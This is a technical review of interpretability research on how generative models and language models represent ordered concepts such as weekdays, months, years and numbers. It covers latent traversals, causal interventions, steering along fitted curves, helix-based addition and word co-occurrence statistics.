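When a traversal stops working, the cause may be the training photographs, the age labels, the decoder or missing structure in the latent space. Jahanian and colleagues separated some of these causes by zooming, shifting or recolouring images from the generator BigGAN and looking for a latent direction w that would make the generator produce the same change. These changes can be computed exactly, so the correct result was known for each image and no one had to label the images. Magnifying by 2 twice is the same as magnifying by 4, so the logarithm of the zoom adds when zooms are combined. Jahanian and colleagues therefore made latent distance proportional to that logarithm.

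Each transformation used a single direction, shared by all 1,000 image classes, which worked over a limited range. Moving along the zoom direction enlarged a cat, but it always stopped growing before it reached the target size. At other limits, the images became unrealistic. The effect also depended on the class. One direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and one that made a jellyfish redder had little effect on a yellow goldfinch.

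To find out whether the training data caused these differences, Jahanian and colleagues sampled 100 classes and compared how much each attribute varied in the real photographs of a class with how far the latent edit could move it. They did this for straight paths and for nonlinear ones, in which a small network chose each step from the current position. The correlations were all positive:

| Path | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
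|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Nonlinear | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Squaring these values shows that variation in the data accounts for 8% to 36% of the differences between classes, so the training data matter, but most of the differences have other causes. A generator can also go beyond its data in some respects. StyleGAN, for example, could produce green faces although its training data contained none.

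The plateau is unlikely to be only a consequence of using straight lines. If the straight paths had failed because the true paths through latent space curve, nonlinear paths should have reached much further, but Jahanian and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well overall. For zoom, the nonlinear path came closer to the target size, but its images were less realistic.

Changing the training is a more direct test of what sets the limits. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Jahanian and colleagues added shifted, zoomed and rotated copies to the training data. The latent edits then matched the target images better and kept the digits intact over larger changes. Training the generator and the direction w together reduced the error further. The improvement from the extra data suggests that missing examples caused part of the original limit. Joint training is harder to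 interpret because, as with transport operators, it reshapes the latent space to suit the chosen path. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, neither change produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

Ageing has no exact target image, so errors in the labels are harder to separate from errors in the path. Kar and colleagues found that two automatic age estimators disagreed by about five years on average on real photographs that one of them had labelled as age 60. Luevano and colleagues found that encoding and decoding a face, with no other edit, made it look younger to their estimator. Either effect could make a consistent operator appear to add different numbers of years at different ages. A researcher could use the same estimators to measure real photographs, their unedited reconstructions and the edited faces. A difference between the photographs and the reconstructions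 comes from the encoder or decoder, and a disagreement between estimators on the same picture comes from the labels. Any unevenness left after correcting for both is better evidence about the path, although a shortage of training faces at some ages could also cause it.

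## Testing whether the network uses the structure: the days of the week

An image generator turns every latent point into a picture, so moving a point usually changes the output. In a language model, however, the activations in a middle layer may have structure that the later layers don't use. Testing whether they use it requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations while the network is running and compares the output with a prediction. The days of the week are the best-studied case.

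### How an intervention works

Suppose a language model's activations for the seven weekdays lie on a circle in some plane, and the model completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Wednesday". At a chosen layer, a researcher replaces the part of the "Monday" activation that lies in the plane with the corresponding part for Thursday, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and runs the remaining layers. The answer should change to "Saturday" if those layers take the day from the plane, but stay "Wednesday" if they take it from the rest of the activation or from a copy at another token.

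Any large enough change will disturb the output, so the intervention should be compared with a random change of equal size. *Shape Happens* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) used this control on questions about dates and times. Adding noise to the subspace that contained a manifold reduced accuracy from 81% to 45%, while adding the same noise to a random subspace changed it by no more than half a percentage point. This shows that the subspace matters, but adding noise can't test whether the manifold's shape matters.

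Making two changes equal in size takes care, because adding a vector to an activation also alters the activation's length. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this by rotating the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant. They record the smallest angle at which the later activations change by more than a set amount.

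Replacing the point for Monday with the point for Thursday tests only whether later layers read the day from the plane. If those layers use a group structure on the plane, one fixed rotation should advance the answer by one day from any starting day. If the group is continuous, rotating by half that angle should also produce a meaningful result.

### Finding the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders. They grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both models, the days lay around a circle in calendar order in the plot for one group, and the months did the same in the plot for another. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal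 components. The first corresponded to the overall strength of the feature, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane when plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether rotating and shifting the axes could split the feature into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that are never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog. For the first case, they measured how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, at the rotation where it helps least. For the second, they found the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points.

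A circle is hard to split either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are turned, and a straight line passes through at most two of seven points on a circle. Among 1,000 groups of directions from GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th on a combined score, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. An egg-shaped loop would also be hard to split either way, so the scores are evidence against two separate features but not for a group.

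### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues then asked the models to calculate with days and months, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, although it has both circles.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to a circle with evenly spaced days. They then moved the point to another day's position on this circle and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts. Using the average instead of keeping q fixed prevents other copies of the original day in the activation from restoring the old answer, so the intervention tests whether the circle is enough by itself.

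They measured the effect with logits, the scores for possible next tokens that a model converts to probabilities. In early layers, moving the point on the circle shifted the logits toward the predicted answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing the top five components. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

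The inserted points were spaced 51.4° apart on an ideal circle, not taken from recorded activations. The later layers therefore still work when an exact orbit of a cyclic group replaces the real, less regular points. This is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they perform rotations.

Engels and colleagues also tried positions inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius, and concluded that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle. They recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model's response changes smoothly between days. To look for intermediate values, they used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late one slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that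 the circle represents continuous time.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, directly tested the space between the days. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. These also formed a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

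To steer the model from one day to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the first curve in turn, then did the same along a straight line for comparison. Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. They ran the same tests on months, letters and ages. The last two columns below give the outputs' total departure from the curve of natural outputs, where lower is better.

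| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight lines | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the second curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

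These results support the claim that the model's output depends on where the activation lies along the curve. They are less relevant to the orbit claim, because a spline can follow any shape. Wurgaft and colleagues did not include a relevant comparison, a path exp(tA)x generated by one matrix. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the model's 32 layers, which leaves few later layers that could distort the response.

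### Seven spokes

Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim challenged the continuous interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026). They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL with 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each in seven versions. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they drew a closed spline through the seven averages, but they intervened at the weekday token in layer 2. To move a Monday sentence to a position σ(u) on the spline, they replaced its activation a with

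a + σ(u) − (average for Monday),

which preserves everything that distinguishes the sentence from the average Monday sentence.

The test relies on earlier work about how networks respond to small changes in their activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. These regions become more distinct with training and in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, describe the same effect on the path between two inputs, where the output changes little except over a short stretch in the middle. If the ring joins seven separate states, the output's sensitivity to small changes should be low at each day and high between days.

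Gupta and colleagues found this pattern when they moved the activation around the ring at layer 2. Equal steps had little effect near the days and a large effect in the arcs between them, so the output advanced in jumps. This contrast grew from layer to layer. The response was smoother when they moved the activation at layer 28 instead.

They also calculated how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28 (layer 42 in GPT-2 XL), at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the ratio of sensitivity between days to sensitivity at the days.

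| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The seven-part pattern is clear in two models. In GPT-2 XL it is weak and appears only for changes along the ring.

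The difference between layers 2 and 28 could have come from the prompts, so they repeated the experiment with the arithmetic questions Wurgaft and colleagues used. The weekday token at layer 2 again gave a stepped response, and the answer position at layer 28 again gave a smooth one. Moving the activation at the weekday token to another day produced the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this fell to zero by layer 22. Moving the activation at the answer position never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The early intervention changes the day in the question, while the late one changes an answer the model has nearly finished computing.

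The steps might also have come from the vocabulary, which has a token for each day but none for the times between. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output before calculating the probabilities. The effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than those of random tokens. The weekday names therefore explain only part of the pattern.

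### Searching for inputs between the days

The arcs between days could still be meaningful despite the high sensitivity there, so Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that might fall on them, the most natural being times of day. If the ring were a continuous calendar, each day would span about 51°, and times near midnight would lie about 25° from the middle of their day.

They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." for 22 clock times. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane, mostly along one separate direction. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size within the plane.

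An intervention then tested whether the small shifts affect the model's estimate of the time. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size had a similarly small effect. A change of that size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore encodes the time of day in a way that affects its predictions, but it does not use position around the ring to do so.

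Uncertainty between two days was another candidate. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the days. As the preference became more even, the activations moved 21% to 27% of the way towards the centre along one day's spoke, but not around the ring. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. Few activations lay between the two days, but the average of the two clusters would have fallen there, so a plot of averages alone could have suggested a smooth path. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern, although the clusters for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

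Finally, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web excerpts that ended in a day of the week. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, so many seemed to lie between days. To find out why, they replaced the final day in each of 32,799 excerpts with the other six in turn, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text shifts all seven days together and sometimes changes the size of the ring, but hardly rotates it.

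Gupta and colleagues note that the spline itself might leave the region of natural activations, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify that region. They also chose a concept with only seven values, and separate states are more likely for such a concept than for a continuous quantity such as colour. Engels, Michaud and Fel commented on a draft, but neither Engels and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues seem to have published a reply by early December 2026.

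### A cyclic group or a continuous one

The sensitivity results can help decide between a continuous group of rotations and a cyclic group of order seven. Let F be the computation from layer 2 to layer 28, and suppose that it respects every rotation R(t) of the weekday plane. Then F(R(t)x) = S(t)F(x), where S(t) is a corresponding distance-preserving action on layer 28. Differentiating with respect to x gives

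J(R(t)x) = S(t)J(x)R(t)⁻¹,

where J is the matrix of derivatives. Multiplying by distance-preserving matrices doesn't change a matrix's overall size, so the network would be equally sensitive at every angle. A cyclic group of order seven requires equal sensitivity only at points that are whole days apart. The ratio of 3.71 in Llama therefore counts against the continuous group but is compatible with the cyclic one.

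This argument concerns the layers after the intervention. The points at layer 2 could still lie on a continuous orbit, with later layers rounding each angle to the nearest day. But infinitely many continuous actions fit seven points equally well, and Gupta and colleagues found no inputs in the arcs between the points that would show which action is correct. The weekday data can therefore be explained, at present, without a continuous circle.

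The cyclic group is also only an approximation. An exact distance-preserving action within the plane would put neighbouring days 51.4° apart, but they are 44° to 60° apart.

The web excerpts also come close to a test of equivariance, because replacing each weekday with the next is a real transformation of the input. Context typically shifts the ring by about 0.6 of its radius, since √(0.65² − 0.23²) = 0.61, and this is a problem for any single rotation of the plane. Rotating such a ring by 51.4° around the usual centre leaves each point about 0.5 radii from where it should be, more than half the distance between neighbouring days. Rotating around each context's own centre would work better. So would adding a fixed vector for each change of day, such as the average Tuesday minus the average Monday, which needs no rotation. Choosing between a group and a list of seven positions therefore requires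 evidence about how the model calculates with days.

### Numbers on a helix

Rotation could be useful for addition, because turning by one angle and then another adds the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the activations for a number a fit a matrix times the list

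(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry grows steadily and each pair goes around a circle, so the points lie on a generalised helix. Adding 1 moves the point a fixed distance along the line and rotates it around the circles by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6°. With an extra coordinate to make the shift linear, the helix is an orbit of a one-parameter group. As with the weekdays, the data determine only the whole steps, because all the inputs were whole numbers.

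To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the activation for a′ with the fitted helix point for a. They measured how much the logit of a + b rose. For comparison, they also tried the real activation for a, its top nine principal components, the helix's circles without its line, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the best result over all layers in GPT-J.

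| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

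For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than principal components, even though the components retain more of the variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On three other tasks, principal components did better, so the activations probably contain additional structure that those tasks need.

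The activations at the last token of the sum also fit a helix, this time for a + b. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to that token. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that process each token separately, build the helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the angles as on a clock face, using identities such as

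cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

This is also the rule for multiplying two rotation matrices, so if the model applies it, the model is composing group elements. But the researchers could not isolate this step, and they note that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different method. Their experiments show that the model uses the helix to represent the numbers being added and the result, but they don't show how it does the addition.

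### A circle that the model does not add with

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the two cases by studying how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the circle of months by six steps of 30°.

They first located the calculation by searching for a small subspace that holds one chosen variable. The method learns which directions to copy from one prompt to another so that the answer changes as predicted. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. At the last token, this worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points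 and a subspace for the answer appeared, so the model combines the two inputs in that MLP.

No circle is detectable at that point. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably recover a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although they could recover one for the starting month or day at its own token across the layers.

Copying activations between tasks gave more direct evidence. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a month question tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from month questions into plain addition produced the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers too large by exactly 100 as correct. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. In a cyclic group of order twelve they are the same element, so the intermediate result cannot be a position on the circle of months.

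The addition itself involves circles, but their periods come from base ten. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Moving the activations along these circles changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted. However, they had to make the inserted circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the activation also encode the sum.

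They traced most of the calculation in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum. For 18 + 4 in the plane with period 10, 18 is at 288° and 4 is at 144°. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the correct position for 22.

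Each of these neurons multiplies two quantities computed from its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends on the starting value and the other on the amount to be added when the task is cyclic. The cosine identity above requires products of this kind. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a language model composes rotations, though it covers only one model and whole-number steps. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions that count backwards or how the model converts 14 to February.

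These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions on weekdays. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token, before the calculation, and Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer at layer 28, after a circle had reappeared. Llama 3.1 8B can thus use the weekday circle to identify the day in the question and to express the answer without rotating the circle in between. Anyone who claims that the network uses a structure therefore has to specify what it uses the structure for, because moving Monday's point to Thursday's gives the same result whether the model then rotates the circle or looks up a number.

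### Error-correcting basins

The steps between weekdays may reflect a more general property of language models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied activations from ordinary text in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a circle around the origin through two activations, sent its points through several layers, and measured how fast the output changed along the circle. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly between them. They call the slow regions basins because the layers pull nearby points closer together relative to points elsewhere.

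Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through more layers, which suggests that the layers correct errors.

If most pairs of unrelated activations have a barrier between them, seven low-sensitivity regions around the seven weekdays are unsurprising. They would be evidence for separate states, but not specifically for a cyclic group. A useful control would be to draw a spline through the activations of seven unrelated words and repeat the measurements. A cyclic symmetry should make the weekday regions more similar to one another than the regions around the unrelated words are.

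The basins also affect what models write. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its activations, and adjusted the vector's length for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text, the model then chose a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% when the vector was kept at the best fixed length.

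A continuous group could still act within a basin. Finlayson and colleagues expect that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. A fairer test would replace weekdays with a quantity that varies continuously in the training data, so that real inputs fill the whole curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues tried one such quantity, the position of a car in a simulated valley, in a small network trained to predict the next video frame. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) reports that steering along straight paths between positions garbled the picture in places and sometimes made the car jump. The smooth movement is evidence that the network uses the intermediate positions. The correlation of 0.99 between activation distances and "behaviour"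 distances is much weaker evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the behaviour from the distances between those same activations and a set of averages.

The curve representing the car's position also closes into a loop, although the position itself is not cyclic. The wall at one end of the valley and the goal at the other are both visually distinctive, and the network gives them similar activations. An intervention can therefore confirm that a network uses a closed curve even when no group of rotations acts on the quantity the curve represents.

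## When the geometry comes from the data or the method

The months of the year lie on a circle even in word embedding models, which never calculate with them. These models learn one fixed vector for each word from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from these frequencies and found a similar shape in the activations of a language model. The derived circle is a group orbit, although no operation in the model maps each month to the next.

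### From word counts to a circle

Suppose one picks pairs of nearby words at random from a large body of text. Let Pᵢ be the chance that a given word of the pair is i, and Pᵢⱼ the chance that the pair is i and j. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure departures from this with

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry of M is 0 for unrelated words, 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, and −2 for words that never occur together. Training a word embedding model is roughly equivalent to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce M. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix of the month vectors is the block of M for the months.

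The main assumption is that the value of M for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so January and March have the same value as June and August. Under this assumption, the block has the repeating pattern that the Gram matrix test detects, and the vectors form an orbit of a cyclic group of order twelve.

To find the shape of the orbit, one multiplies the block by a wave with n cycles per year, whose value at month j is cos(2πnj/12). Row i of the product is

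Σ C(d) cos(2πn(i + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12)] × cos(2πni/12),

where both sums run over d = 0 to 11. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards. The product is therefore the same wave multiplied by a constant, the bracket, which makes the wave an eigenvector and the bracket its eigenvalue λₙ. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. PCA coordinates are eigenvectors scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, so for n = 1 to 5 month j has the coordinates

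√(λₙ/6) × (cos(2πnj/12), sin(2πnj/12))

in the nth plane. Each plane contains a circle, which the months go around n times a year.

C determines which circle is largest. Suppose, for illustration, that C halves with every month of separation, from 1 at d = 0 to 0.016 at d = 6. Then λ₁ is 1.98, λ₂ is 0.98 and λ₃ is 0.61, so the top two principal components arrange the months once around a circle in calendar order. These two components explain only 44% of the variance. The next component rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into the saddle shape seen in three-dimensional plots.

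### Years on a rippled curve

Years don't wrap around, so the ends of the range matter. Karkada and colleagues solved the case in which C falls exponentially with the gap between two years. The components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and each frequency has a single wave instead of a cosine and sine pair. The slowest waves bend the timeline into an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically.

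The missing partners affect tests of the orbit claim. For the months, the vectors still form an orbit when projected onto the top few pairs of components. For the years, the distance between two full vectors depends only on the gap between the years, but a projection onto a few components loses this property. On a single sine wave, for instance, neighbouring years are far apart where the wave is steep and close together where it turns. The projected vectors can therefore fail an orbit test that the full vectors would pass.

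### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a 25,000-word vocabulary. They fitted the exponential to the counts and used it to predict the shapes for the months and for the years 1700 to 2020. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched the embeddings well, but the absolute sizes did not, because the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The activations of Gemma 2 2B also had the predicted shapes, although the comparison is largely visual and uses one prompt template for each kind of word.

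The exceptions reflect how words are used in the text. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components for the word embeddings. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses at unusual length. In Gemma, "May" also stays off the circle when it is the whole prompt. After the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place over successive layers, which counts of word pairs alone do not explain.

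Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, and years with the same last digit have similar activations. Two years share a last digit exactly when the gap between them is a multiple of ten, so this similarity depends only on the gap, and the Gram matrix test can't distinguish it from similarity due to time. An untrained copy of Gemma would be a useful control, since prompts that end in the same token should have similar activations even before training.

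### Erasing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, erasing those co-occurrences should destroy it. The abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but Karkada and colleagues actually edited the matrix, setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months so that Mᵢⱼ became 0. Deleting sentences would have been less precise, because it would also have changed the months' co-occurrences with every other word in those sentences.

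Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order (again with "May" left out of the PCA), and their Gram matrix even came close to the erased values. The months' co-occurrences with other words preserve the seasonal information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the 144 erased entries change the matrix by a fixed amount. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps only the strongest patterns, including the seasonal one.

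In a smaller version of the test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This comparison is less convincing because Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words with a score that already used the calendar order. A fairer control would compute the same score for a shuffled calendar, pick the highest-scoring words, and check whether the months then form a circle in the shuffled order. However, adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly, and the test on the whole vocabulary involved no word selection.

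These tests show what causes the circle in word embeddings. For Gemma, the only evidence is that the shapes match. A causal test would require training a language model on text with altered statistics.

### Circles from correlations and circles from a task

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same circle in a network that receives no word order. The researchers turned passages of WikiText into lists of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which words were present, and trained an autoencoder to compress the lists. The autoencoder's vectors for the months formed a circle, and so did the twelve month entries of the raw lists when the researchers applied PCA to them without a network.

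The circle also depended on the number of latent dimensions. In artificial data with twelve features correlated in a ring, autoencoders with fewer than six latent dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. On real text, the month vectors also became nearly perpendicular as the autoencoder grew, while Roman numerals kept their order at larger sizes. Correlated data therefore produces a circle only if the network also has few dimensions relative to the number of features or is under pressure to keep its weights small.

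Networks can also build a circle that the data don't contain. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition and another to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once, so no input appeared with any other more often than by chance. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities as a map. The researchers then measured test accuracy with only the coordinates that form the circles or the map, and again with only those coordinates removed.

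| Activations | Modular addition | City directions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 97.9% |
| Circle or map coordinates only | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything except those coordinates | 3.1% | 22.4% |

This supports the use claim for both networks. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds of geometry by checking whether the arrangement matches the correlations in the data. This test gives a clear answer when one of the two causes is absent. But in a language model, the months are correlated and the model also answers questions about them, so a circle that matches the correlations might or might not have a use.

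### Choosing the scale after seeing the data

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept as a set with distances, such as dates with the number of days between them. They assume that the cosine similarity of the activations for two nearby dates is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between the dates. From this, they prove that lengths along the curve of activations are proportional to lengths in the concept.

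In an OpenAI text embedding model, distances along the curve for the 365 dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with distances in days. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in the right order, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to be proportional to time. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

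A model may well place recent years further apart, but the evidence for the new scale comes from the same data used to choose it. The new scale also changes the group's action from adding a fixed number of years to multiplying the number of years before 2019 by a fixed factor. If the right scale depends on the model's release date, a model from 2026 should fit log(2026 − year) better than log(2019 − year), and one could test that prediction with the scale fixed before looking at the model's activations.

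Modell and colleagues also report that their distances usually fitted only after projection to a few dimensions, and that the discarded components often had clear structure too. When they plotted the known weekday and month circles in three dimensions, the loops bent out of the plane, as the derivation from word counts predicts for the months.

### An orbit without a transformation

If C described the counts exactly, the orbit claim would be true of the month vectors. But a word embedding is a lookup table, so it never applies the matrix that takes each month to the next, and no operation on its input corresponds to that matrix.

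One can reply that the symmetry of the counts is a fact about the world. December is near January in the text because the two months have the same weather and holidays, so a model that recovers the circular order of the months from text has learned something true. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues similarly that some parts of the world have an intrinsic relational structure, which is reflected in how words co-occur, so a model trained on words can acquire a geometry that maps onto the world in limited domains. It gives colour terms as an example, but concedes that the mapping can be imperfect.

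The reply correctly explains why the manifold and orbit claims hold, but it doesn't address the equivariance and use claims, which are the subject of the objection. A model can learn that the year is cyclic without having an operator for "one month later" that works on whole sentences, and without using the circle to count months. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, counts months by treating August as 8 and adding in base ten.

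The reply is also limited, because text sometimes differs from the world, and the embeddings then follow the text. For example, time passed evenly during the world wars and May is as regular a month as June, but word counts suggest otherwise. Researchers can use such cases to test what a model has learned, because word counts and the world give different predictions. Gemma's correction of "May" in context shows that a language model can do better than its word counts in at least one such case.

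### Waves and arches from smooth data

The points in the examples so far had a real order, but PCA can also produce an orderly shape from data whose only regularity is smoothness. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) showed that PCA returns oscillating components for signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

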